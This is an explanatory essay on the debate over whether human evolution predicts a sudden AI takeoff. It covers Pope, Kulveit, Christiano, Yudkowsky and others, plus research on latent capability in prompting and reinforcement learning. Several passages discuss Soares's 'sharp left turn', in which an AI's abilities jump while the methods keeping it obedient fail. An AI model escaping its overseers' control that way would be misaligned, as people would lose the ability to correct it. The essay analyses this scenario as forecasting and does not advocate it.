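
Most animals pass on almost none of what they learn, so it is lost when they die. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities took off because culture began to save some of what people learned. He accepts that humans had an overhang, but he thinks that AI training wastes nothing comparable and that the human case therefore gives us no reason to expect an overhang in AI.

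### Learning lost at death

Pope was answering a prediction that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in 2022. Soares expects an AI system's abilities to spread suddenly across many fields, while the methods that kept it obedient stop working. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His main precedent is human evolution, because people flew to the Moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

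As Pope presents the comparison, natural selection corresponds to AI training, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal settings. Human brains correspond to some ability to learn that training happens to produce. People came to advance much faster than their genes could change, so an AI system might likewise start improving much faster than training could improve it.

Pope explains the human case in four steps:

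1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but their learning disappears when they die, and their offspring have to start again.
2. Each generation of natural selection changes the species' genes only slightly, so abilities improve very slowly.
3. Humans began to pass on part of what they had learned, so each generation could build on the one before.
4. Brains learn so much faster than genes change that keeping even a tiny share of this learning sped up progress enormously.

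In this account, the stored capacity is the brain's ability to learn, and the missing condition is a way to keep what people learned, so brains did not have to improve suddenly.

Pope supports the last step with a rough calculation. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers a low estimate, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

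Natural selection makes one update per generation. If culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it gains about 126,000 updates in that time, so Pope concludes that culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. If it kept only one part in a million, it would still be more than 1,000 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, but a generation of selection can change how common many genes are. Most brain updates also add nothing to what the species knows. Every child, for example, makes millions of them while learning to walk. The share of learning that is both new and worth keeping could be far below one part in 10,000. The figure of 100,000 is an illustration rather than a measurement, although culture could lose much more learning than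 Pope supposes and still outpace genes.

### Where AI developers spend their computing

To recreate this waste, AI developers would have to train a vast number of models at length, delete them all, and keep only a slight change to the design for the next batch. Pope points out that nobody would choose such an expensive method. Developers instead use small models to find a good design, then use most of their computing power for one long training run and keep the result.

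They do usually start each new model from scratch, which discards the training of the old one. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last, so reusing the old training would not help much. If every model uses k times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used this fraction of what the newest one uses:

1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

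If k is 10, the earlier models together used a ninth as much as the newest. If k is 2, they used as much as the newest, so reusing all of it would double the total. Both gains are far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

Pope's description of AI development has not held up well, though. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The split is rough because Epoch AI based it on reports of OpenAI's expenses and its own estimates of training costs, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes the same pattern at other AI companies. Leading models also don't always use more computing than the ones before them. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5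 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's total spending on research computing probably rose even though the final run shrank.

Pope's conclusion still holds despite these errors because the numbers are so far apart. If OpenAI had put all its research computing into final training runs, those runs would have been ten times as large. That is a big gain, but the one Pope calculates for culture is 10,000 times larger. Researchers also use what they learn from experiments to design the next model, so the experiments were not wasted.

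Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are a harder case for Pope's argument. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether training them recreates the two levels of human evolution, with a lot of thinking inside each attempt and only a small lasting change afterwards. Another commenter replied that developers can adjust a model in response to its working, while natural selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. Reasoning models may discard a lot of useful thinking, but they begin each attempt with everything they learned in earlier training, rather than starting from nothing as a newborn animal does.

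### Were animals already passing on what they learned?

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit rejects Pope's claim that animals had no way to pass on their learning. Young animals copy their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. Passing on information is so useful that it has evolved many times. Kulveit argues that if a huge gain was available to any species that could do this, many species should have built civilisations.

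Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. They make up about 10% of the neurons in parts of the monkey brain, and he takes this as a sign that monkeys have ample capacity to copy their parents. But these neurons can fire without the monkey learning anything new, so they are weak evidence of how much knowledge passes between generations.

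Pope replies that these channels already carry about as much as they can. A young chimpanzee that copies its mother may learn what she knew, but its own offspring will know no more than she did. Copying therefore gives each generation of chimpanzees the same advantage over relying on genes alone, whereas human knowledge keeps growing.

This explains well why other species have no civilisations, but not why humans could pass on so much more. Kulveit doubts that a lack of room for information held other species back, and he thinks nobody knows what changed. People may have grown cleverer by trying to outwit one another, or they may have become less aggressive and better at working together. He is most interested in the possibility that culture was a second kind of evolution, in which ideas vary, compete and spread from brain to brain. If so, people found fire, language and trade through this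 new process, and the gains need not have depended on how much learning had been wasted before.

A search of this kind can start abruptly. Kulveit compares it to a virus, which dies out if each patient infects slightly fewer than one other person on average but causes an epidemic if each infects slightly more. If a population's knowledge shrank by 1% every generation, only about 0.004% of it would be left after 1,000 generations. If it grew by 1% instead, it would end up about 21,000 times as large. A slight improvement in copying could be enough to turn shrinkage into growth. As with Henrich's threshold for skills, though, crossing this one need not bring rapid progress, since knowledge growing at 1% a generation takes about 1,700 years to double.

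Pope and Kulveit also disagree about what culture added. Pope describes it as more and better training data for each new brain. Kulveit thinks it may have been more like a software improvement, as when modems let a telephone line carry far more information. Language could have done the same for channels that animals already had. He also imagines a world in which our ancestors gain a great advantage by repeating a short magic formula. They could long have had plenty of capacity to remember it and lacked only the formula itself. Their abilities would jump when somebody stumbled on it, and no one could have predicted the jump by adding up wasted learning.

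Pope answers that the waste only had to be necessary for the human jump, not sufficient. Even if other conditions mattered too, AI development would still lack something the jump required. Kulveit objects that this makes the claim too vague, because almost anything could then count as the wasted resource, even the energy stored in firewood. The objection is fair because Pope rules out a similar jump in AI by comparing amounts of computing, which works only if the resource that culture released was something like computing.

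Better transmission might also have achieved little without better brains. Another commenter on Pope's post imagined a species that magically passes on everything its members learn. Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge might be only 30% better at living as meerkats. That number is a guess, but the example illustrates that each species may have a limit on what it can do with inherited knowledge. Even if our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, as Pope assumes, this limit might have risen suddenly.

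Kulveit's main example of waste in AI is that GPT-4 loses what a user explains to it once the user opens a new conversation, whereas a person would remember it. A commenter who sided with Pope replied that training a model takes far more computing than the model uses to learn within conversations, so saving that learning would not release anything more powerful than training. The gap narrows as people use models more. But to match Pope's figure for culture, the discarded learning would have to exceed training by a factor of about 100,000.

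However, the amount of computing a conversation uses is a poor measure of its value. An engineer might need only a minute to tell a model why a design failed, and no amount of training would teach the model the reason if nobody had written it down. Pope grants that current training is not perfectly efficient, but he doubts that it has an overhang of comparable size that developers could easily exploit. How much AI systems would gain from better memory is a separate question.

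### Can a case we understand still be evidence?

Pope concludes from this that if we understand why humans jumped ahead, and the cause is absent from AI development, there is no reason to mention evolution at all when forecasting AI progress. He compares evolution to an imaginary car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies don't need to study its cars to avoid that problem.

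The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that historical cases always differ in their details, so Pope's standard would rule out most comparisons with the past. He also argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, we would presumably think a sudden jump in AI less likely. The much faster development that actually happened should therefore make us think such a jump more likely.

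In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope argues that the human jump is strong evidence of a general tendency for learning systems to make sudden jumps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. He thinks it would have been almost certain anyway, because of the learning lost at death. The table shows how much the probability of a jump without the tendency matters to someone who initially gives the tendency a 20% chance of existing and assumes it would have made the human jump certain.

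| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Probability of a general tendency after learning of the jump |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Mowshowitz accepts that if the human jump was bound to happen, it is not evidence of anything more general. In that case, he and Pope would do better to argue about the causes directly. But he thinks most people would not have found the jump obvious before they knew about it. If Kulveit is right that we don't know why humans took off, Pope can't be sure that the last row applies.

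Pope's argument could hold even if the jump was not inevitable, though. If the jump had a 10% chance whether or not a general tendency exists, the human case still favours neither view. So the failure of other species to make a similar jump does not refute him. He needs only to show that a general tendency would not have made the human jump more likely, but that is hard without knowing what caused it.

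### Fast takeoff by other routes

Pope does not claim that AI progress must be slow. He allows two ways in which it could become very fast:

- AI systems could help with AI research, and progress might accelerate sharply around the time they contributed more than people did.
- AI systems could look for data that would teach them new skills. For instance, a system that wanted to get better at bioengineering might gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists could.

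He expects either route to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also thinks developers could experiment with both in advance. As he uses the term, a sharp left turn requires a sudden loss of control as well as rapid progress, so a fast takeoff would not by itself prove Soares right.

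Mowshowitz thinks the two routes resemble culture more than Pope admits, because in both cases learners produce better material for training later learners. He also thinks that if an AI system matched human researchers, running many fast copies of it could speed up research enormously, even if AI systems did only part of the work at first. Since earlier transformations of human life took centuries or longer, he considers a takeoff within a few years sharp enough to worry about.

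Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, makes a narrower criticism. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope explains only how people pass on ideas. Science also requires rejecting bad ideas and building on good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that the AI models then publicly available could not do this to any significant degree in a way that permanently improved them. He expects a major change once they can, though probably over a longer period than a single training run.

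Pope had already answered part of this in the comments on his own post. He wrote that an AI system can teach itself if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, because it can generate many answers and train on the best. This works very well in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where software can check a proof. It works less well for scientific theories or military strategies, which are much harder to test. Byrnes replies that people's judgement improves with practice even when nobody can give them the right answers. If AI systems can improve their judgement in the same way, they could make rapid progress in many more fields than Pope expects.

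### The wait for farming

This dispute depends mostly on whether the amount of wasted learning determined the size of the human jump. If it did, comparing computing budgets is a reasonable way to check for an overhang in AI, and the comparison shows nothing close to the human case. If culture was instead a new kind of search, or depended on a discovery such as language, a small change in how AI systems learn could have large effects even though developers waste little computing.

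The long wait for farming counts against that premise. If culture really moved 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, the 48,000-year lag before farming would equal 4.8 billion years of natural selection, longer than life has existed on Earth. The amount of learning that culture could save evidently did not determine how fast technology advanced.

Pope's account therefore explains how cumulative culture began much better than it explains why farming came so late. The people who left Africa already had language and taught their children, so they had escaped the loss that Pope describes, but they still had to wait for the ice age to end before they could farm.

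He could answer that culture kept far less than one part in 10,000 of what people learned until they had villages, writing and schools. That would fit the slow pace of prehistoric technology. But it would also mean that people reduced the waste gradually over many thousands of years, so even the human overhang did not produce a sudden jump.

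## Which other differences between evolution and AI development weaken the comparison?

Lost learning, which Pope also discusses in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, is only one of the ways AI development differs from human evolution. The researcher Anson Ho builds on a distinction by Steven Byrnes to sort such comparisons into three levels: the search process, the mind it produces, and that mind's effects.

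| Level | Human history | AI development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search process | Natural selection favours genes that help their carriers reproduce | Developers look for designs and training methods that make systems useful | What the search favours, and how often it is known to have succeeded |
| Resulting mind | A brain that stayed roughly the same for about 48,000 years before farming | Models that developers replace every few months | Fixed or growing capacity |
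| Effects | Farming, cities and industry over 12,000 years | Changes in work and research that have only begun | No shared clock |

Evolution and AI development could match in how fast minds improve without matching in how much those minds change society. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices the tripling from 5 to 15, but the tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

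### Natural selection was not aiming at technology

Over a few million years, our ancestors went from abilities much like a chimpanzee's to building spacecraft. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that this tells us little about AI, because natural selection had not been working on the relevant abilities for most of the time before. His argument has four steps:

1. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at these things, but natural selection had little reason to favour them.
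2. Natural selection can't look ahead. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge, even if their group eventually gains a great deal.
3. When circumstances changed and these abilities began to pay, natural selection could improve them quickly.
4. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they should make such improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

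Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have got into that position. Rohin Shah, defending Christiano's argument, gives the example of a physics student who picks up abstract algebra quickly after years of related mathematics. Anyone who looked only at the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, but the student had been getting steadily better at physics.

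In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo evaluates the argument by asking whether any simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more capable. He gives the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the argument needs both to be true, and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right. But Ngo stresses that his estimates are rough, and he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

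By a simple change, he means something like one that 100,000 years of selection for culture could have produced. Whether such changes existed depends on why other apes have so little culture:

| Main reason other apes lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Developers who aim for similar skills could improve them steadily |
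| Cultural skills are not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% | Their value could rise quickly once other skills are good enough |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Developers could add them quickly once other skills are in place |

The second row rests partly on how copying errors add up. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) people, counting the first. That is 10 people when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more useful. The rise is steep but not sudden, and learners would master easy skills such as cracking nuts long before hard ones such as building boats. The number of skills a species can keep might therefore grow gradually, even if each skill has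 a fairly sharp threshold.

Ngo's second question is harder for Christiano to answer. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed the approach that later became the basis of modern AI. Developers may also train systems for the wrong thing, because they can only train for what they can measure, such as accuracy at predicting the next word in a text, and have to hope that other abilities follow. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same objection, arguing that developers who use rough substitutes for intelligence may stumble on large gains much as evolution did.

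Even so, an AI system can be useful without having every ability. As Ngo notes, people can do the parts of a job that it can't, whereas a wild animal has to manage for itself. Developers can therefore profit more easily from small improvements, which supports Christiano's claim about usefulness even if developers miss some important ideas.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Christiano's argument focuses too much on what natural selection favoured and too little on what it produced. In a 2021 online debate with Christiano, he pointed out that brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants. Natural selection cannot have added all the necessary abilities one by one. He concludes that some small changes to a mind bring very broad gains, and that AI developers could find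 such a change too.

Yudkowsky grants that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. He also notes that the AI systems of 2021 already handled a wide range of tasks, though with a shallower understanding than a chimpanzee's. But chimpanzees share most of our brain design and have made nowhere near a tenth of our progress toward reaching the Moon, so he sees no reason to assume that a system with 95% of the necessary technology would have even 10% of the impact.

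*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point using a landscape where height stands for intelligence. Evolution moves by small steps, so if it rose suddenly, it must have reached a cliff. A commenter replied that natural selection may not have favored intelligence until recently. Once it did, even a smooth slope could have produced rapid progress by evolutionary standards. Both explanations fit the fossil record, so we can't tell from human evolution whether AI developers will meet a cliff.

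Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a civilisation. On Christiano's view, the monkeys should progress much more steadily than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting another jump.

The debate also produced a small test involving AI itself. Christiano predicted that coding assistants, then almost useless in his view, would gradually improve and greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. They have become far more useful over several years. But Yudkowsky had said that impressive forerunners would not rule out a later jump, so this progress supports Christiano's picture without refuting Yudkowsky's.

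On balance, the difference in aims weakens the argument for a jump if partial improvements are worth having. It also weakens the gradualist argument, because a search with a goal can be much faster than one without. The difference applies more to the split from chimpanzees than to the wait for farming. Ice-age people already had good reasons to look for more food, but they couldn't get a stable climate by searching for one. AI developers can deliberately look for many of the things their systems lack.

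### AI capacity does not stand still

Human mental capacity probably changed little in the 48,000 years between the spread out of Africa and the first farms, but the conditions for using it changed a great deal. AI developers, by contrast, build more capable models while they and their customers find better ways to use the existing ones, so they may use up an overhang as it forms.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose AI's total ability grows at a rate g each month, and developers learn to use a fraction u of whatever ability is still unused. The unused share of the total then settles at

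unused share = g/(g + u)

With ability growing at 5% a month, the result depends on how quickly developers learn to use it:

| Unused ability put to use each month | Unused share | Increase in usable ability if all of it were released at once | Equivalent growth at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.25 times | 4 to 5 months |
| 5% | 50% | 2 times | 14 months |
| 1% | 83% | 6 times | 3 years |

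The rates are invented, and nobody can measure ability on such a tidy scale. Still, the table shows that an overhang can occur even while the stock of ability is growing. Developers can limit its size if they can keep putting some of the unused ability to work. Ice-age people could make little use of their capacity for farming because the obstacle lasted for tens of thousands of years.

A single missing idea could have a similar effect in AI, and Ngo thinks the size of the jump would depend on how ideas and computing power combine. If an idea replaces 90 units of computing power, it gives developers with 10 units the equivalent of 100 but adds only 9% for those with 1,000, so new ideas make less difference as computing power grows. If the idea instead makes every unit ten times as productive, it adds the equivalent of 90 units for the first group and 9,000 for the second, so it adds more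 the later developers find it. Ngo's best guess is that AI has moved towards this second situation, because researchers increasingly use ideas to get more out of large amounts of computing power rather than to do without it.

Christiano thinks progress can jump when people have neglected an area or held back from using the technology they have. He attributes the sudden progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, largely to a big laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expects fewer such surprises in an industry that is already spending heavily. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's, though, if an industry that had spent $100 billion on research in its entire history then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to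 its abilities, and then changed their minds.

The contrast between fixed human capacity and growing AI capacity weakens the case for a jump most when many developers are free to use each improvement. It also weakens the gradualist case, because prehistory shows how fast people with roughly the same brains built up knowledge, while AI developers can improve the minds themselves, copy them, and give them knowledge that people have already recorded.

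Alexander describes an example that Yudkowsky used to argue against assuming that old rates of progress will continue. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and get through the time from Socrates to Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be odd to expect them to need the same year and a half as human engineers to double the density of transistors on a chip. Alexander adds that factories, materials and other inputs would slow them down, so progress would not speed up a millionfold. But we can't estimate the size of the gain from the human record, because no one in it ever had a faster brain.

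### One known case, and only its descendants to study it

We know of only one species that developed advanced technology. Its ancestors acquired larger brains, language, a better ability to copy one another and closer cooperation, and it is hard to tell which mattered most without another case to compare. Neanderthals come closest to a second case. They had large brains, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, well before the ice age ended, so their failure to farm is weak evidence about what their minds lacked.

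Observer selection is also a problem, because what we can observe depends on our being here to observe it. Suppose a million planets have animals as clever as apes, and 100,000 of those planets produce a species that achieves technological takeoff if takeoff is easy, but only one does if it is hard. Either way, everyone who studies the question will find a takeoff in their own past, so we may learn nothing about how likely takeoff was from the fact that our ancestors achieved it.

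Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have examined this problem in relation to AI. Part of the answer depends on which of two disputed rules one uses:

- The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist, or from some relevant group of them. In the example, both hypotheses then predict equally well that an observer will find a takeoff in the past. Our own history does not favour either.
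- The self-indication assumption tells people to reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who might have existed. If each successful planet has the same number of observers, there are 100,000 times as many when takeoff is easy, so our existence favours that hypothesis by 100,000 to one.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. The choice matters because many people argue that if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, AI developers should be able to do so with no more effort. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast when powerful AI might arrive, estimated that matching all the computation in evolution from the earliest animals to modern humans would take about 10⁴¹ basic arithmetic operations. That looks like a cautious upper limit if evolution was not unusually lucky. But if only one planet in a thousand would have produced human-level intelligence with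 that much computation, repeating the search until it succeeded would take about 10⁴⁴ operations on average.

Some evidence is less vulnerable to this problem. Crows and octopuses evolved complex learning and memory separately from us, and we would be here even if they had not. Their evolution suggests that much of what intelligence requires is not extremely hard to evolve, although neither built a technological civilisation. Similarly, farming began separately in western Asia, China and Mexico. Western Asian farmers could have had literate descendants even if nobody in the other two regions had planted a crop, so the existence of people to study farming does not explain why it began in all three.

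Observer selection weakens the inference from humans and chimpanzees to a jump in AI, since the change that set our ancestors apart may have been a rare accident that developers would struggle to repeat. It doesn't explain the length of the lag, because beings could look back on a takeoff after a wait of 5,000 years or 500,000. A bigger problem for the gradualist argument is that it relies on a single case, and one slow history can't establish that intelligent beings generally need thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge behind advanced technology.

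### Ten days or 160 years?

Even if evolution and AI development were otherwise alike, there would be no agreed way to convert one timescale into the other. If human evolution since the split from chimpanzees took six million years, the 12,000 years since the first farms are 0.2% of it. The modern history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is about 14 years long if counted from a striking success in image recognition in 2012, so the same share of it would be about 10 days.

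But 12,000 years is also 480 human generations of 25 years each. If a generation of AI models lasts four months, 480 generations will take 160 years. Both calculations start from the same 12,000 years, but 160 years is more than 5,000 times as long as 10 days.

Other ways of converting the timescale to AI development give different answers. Alexander matches 500 million years of animal evolution with the history of AI since the Dartmouth conference of the mid-1950s. On that scale, the seven million years he allows between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans last about one year. Someone could also count the total years lived by all people instead of calendar years. Fabiano and Clare estimate that less than 9% of those years came before 8000 BC.

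| What the conversion matches | 12,000 years since farming began | 48,000-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million years of animal evolution with 70 years of AI research | 15 hours | 2.5 days |
| Six million years of human evolution with 14 years of deep learning | 10 days | 41 days |
| All years lived by *Homo sapiens* with 14 years of deep learning | about 13 years | about 7 months |
| One human generation with four months of AI development | 160 years | 640 years |

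The third row even reverses the order, so that the wait is much shorter than what followed it, because so few people were alive during the ice age. (It assumes an average population of 3 million during the lag.)

None of these conversions is well justified. The first two depend heavily on where the histories start, and they assume that AI development moves in proportion to evolution. The last equates a new model with a new generation of people, but people born 25 years apart have much the same brains, while a new model may be far more capable than the old one.

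Comparing growth rates avoids having to match dates, but the answer is still unclear. AI Impacts estimates that the doubling time of world output fell from about 45,000 years to 6,000 around the start of farming. The same proportional change today would cut a doubling time of 19 years to about two and a half. Hanson estimates that farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and a speedup that large would cut the 19 years to four weeks. Both estimates rely on very uncertain figures for prehistoric output.

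Christiano claims that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but uses a comparison with evolution to argue that the gap could be very short. In the past 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their ways of thinking to barely being able to build AI. Since 10,000 years is almost nothing in evolutionary time, he suggests that the equivalent gap in AI might be a month, or even an hour.

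Christiano instead compares the new process with the one it is overtaking. He argues that cultural change overtook genetic change when it became equally fast, without first having to become thousands of times faster. By the same reasoning, AI should overtake human researchers when it contributes to progress about as fast as they do, and he guesses that its impact would then take about a year to double. Takeoff could still be rapid. If AI doubled the speed of research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the later ones would fit within a year.

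Yudkowsky objects that nobody can say when in prehistory human intelligence became exactly as fast as evolution. He also doubts that researchers can meaningfully measure overall progress in AI. The first objection is hard to answer, but Christiano's method does not need a date from prehistory. Researchers can track how much computing a given task requires each year and how much AI speeds up their work. These measurements are incomplete, but they can reveal an acceleration in AI research without anyone deciding how many days of that research correspond to 12,000 years of farming.

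## Do AI models hold stored capability that new conditions release?

Unlike archaeologists, AI developers can keep a model's internal settings fixed, change the conditions around it and measure how much better it performs. If it performs much better, some of its ability was latent, unless the new conditions supplied that ability.

### Better prompts, tools and programs

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training run. To compare gains on different tests, they expressed each one as a "compute-equivalent gain", which they calculate as follows:

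1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the computing C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the method helped as much as five times the training would have. Most of the methods studied gained more than 5 on at least one test, and several gained more than 20.

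| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step working | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Showing a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Training the model to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
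| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Giving parts of a task to copies of the model | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |

These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, so they could often give only a lower bound, and they trust the overall pattern more than any single number. Each gain also applies to particular tests, whereas more training tends to help with everything.

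Only part of the gain came from ability already stored in the models. A calculator adds ability from outside, because it does arithmetic that the model could not do reliably. Asking for step-by-step working only gives the model more time to work through the problem, so it is better evidence of latent capacity, although each answer then takes about ten times as much computing.

If leading developers quadruple their training compute every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of scaling, and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. Either would be a large jump if it applied to every task and arrived at once. But the methods arrived one by one, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how large their combined gain would be.

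Stored capability also had little time to build up. Many of the methods that release it worked only once models were large enough. Researchers published step-by-step prompting in 2022, about two years after GPT-3 appeared, and anyone could use it the day it was published.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A bigger change came with reasoning models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the base model, meaning the model before this training, could already produce those solutions, reinforcement learning is releasing stored capability, and otherwise it is creating new capability.

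Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 256 |
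|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | Almost 100% |

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks incapable on an ordinary test that allows one attempt, but it will very likely succeed at least once in 256. If training only makes such solutions more common, it should raise the score on one attempt much more than the score on 256.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds, the base models solved as many and then more. On one set of problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment,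 training raised the success rate on one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read each model's working for the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Programming problems, where a guess rarely passes every test, showed the same pattern. The researchers' claim that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning is less secure, because it relies partly on a comparison of responses to only two problems.

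Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same gains with no training at all. They take an answer from the base model, repeatedly rewrite it from a random point onwards, and tend to keep the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. The method aims to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It never checks whether an answer is correct. These are the results for one model with 7 billion parameters:

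| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary setting that favours likelier words | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, the sampling method achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and an ordinary sampling setting achieved two-thirds of it. The method takes more computation because it generates nearly nine times as much text. On another model, it beat reinforcement learning in programming by a wide margin, but that comparison means little because the training had made the model worse at programming than it was at the start.

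Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the strongest reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already virtually certain to solve it in 256. Most training therefore goes to problems where it can't raise the 256-attempt score, and it lowers that score on other problems by making the model's answers less varied. The total score could therefore fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems. When they followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times, some became solvable during training, although the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

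The researchers then designed a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems. It raised the 256-attempt score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this was a gain of three problems, and scores on two larger sets of difficult problems barely changed. Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

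A little outside help had a larger effect. If every attempt at a problem fails, a model learns nothing from it under the usual training method, because no attempt did better than the average. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed each model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than the base models when given 256 attempts at each. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they solved 0.5 points fewer than the base models. About 60 worked solutions can hardly contain much new mathematics, so they may have released something the models nearly had. But the teacher also supplied methods the models had not found alone, much as an inherited technique might help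 a person.

Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training mostly amplifies patterns from its earliest stages. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. That is a small number, and the features' appearance does not show how much they contributed to the model's scores.

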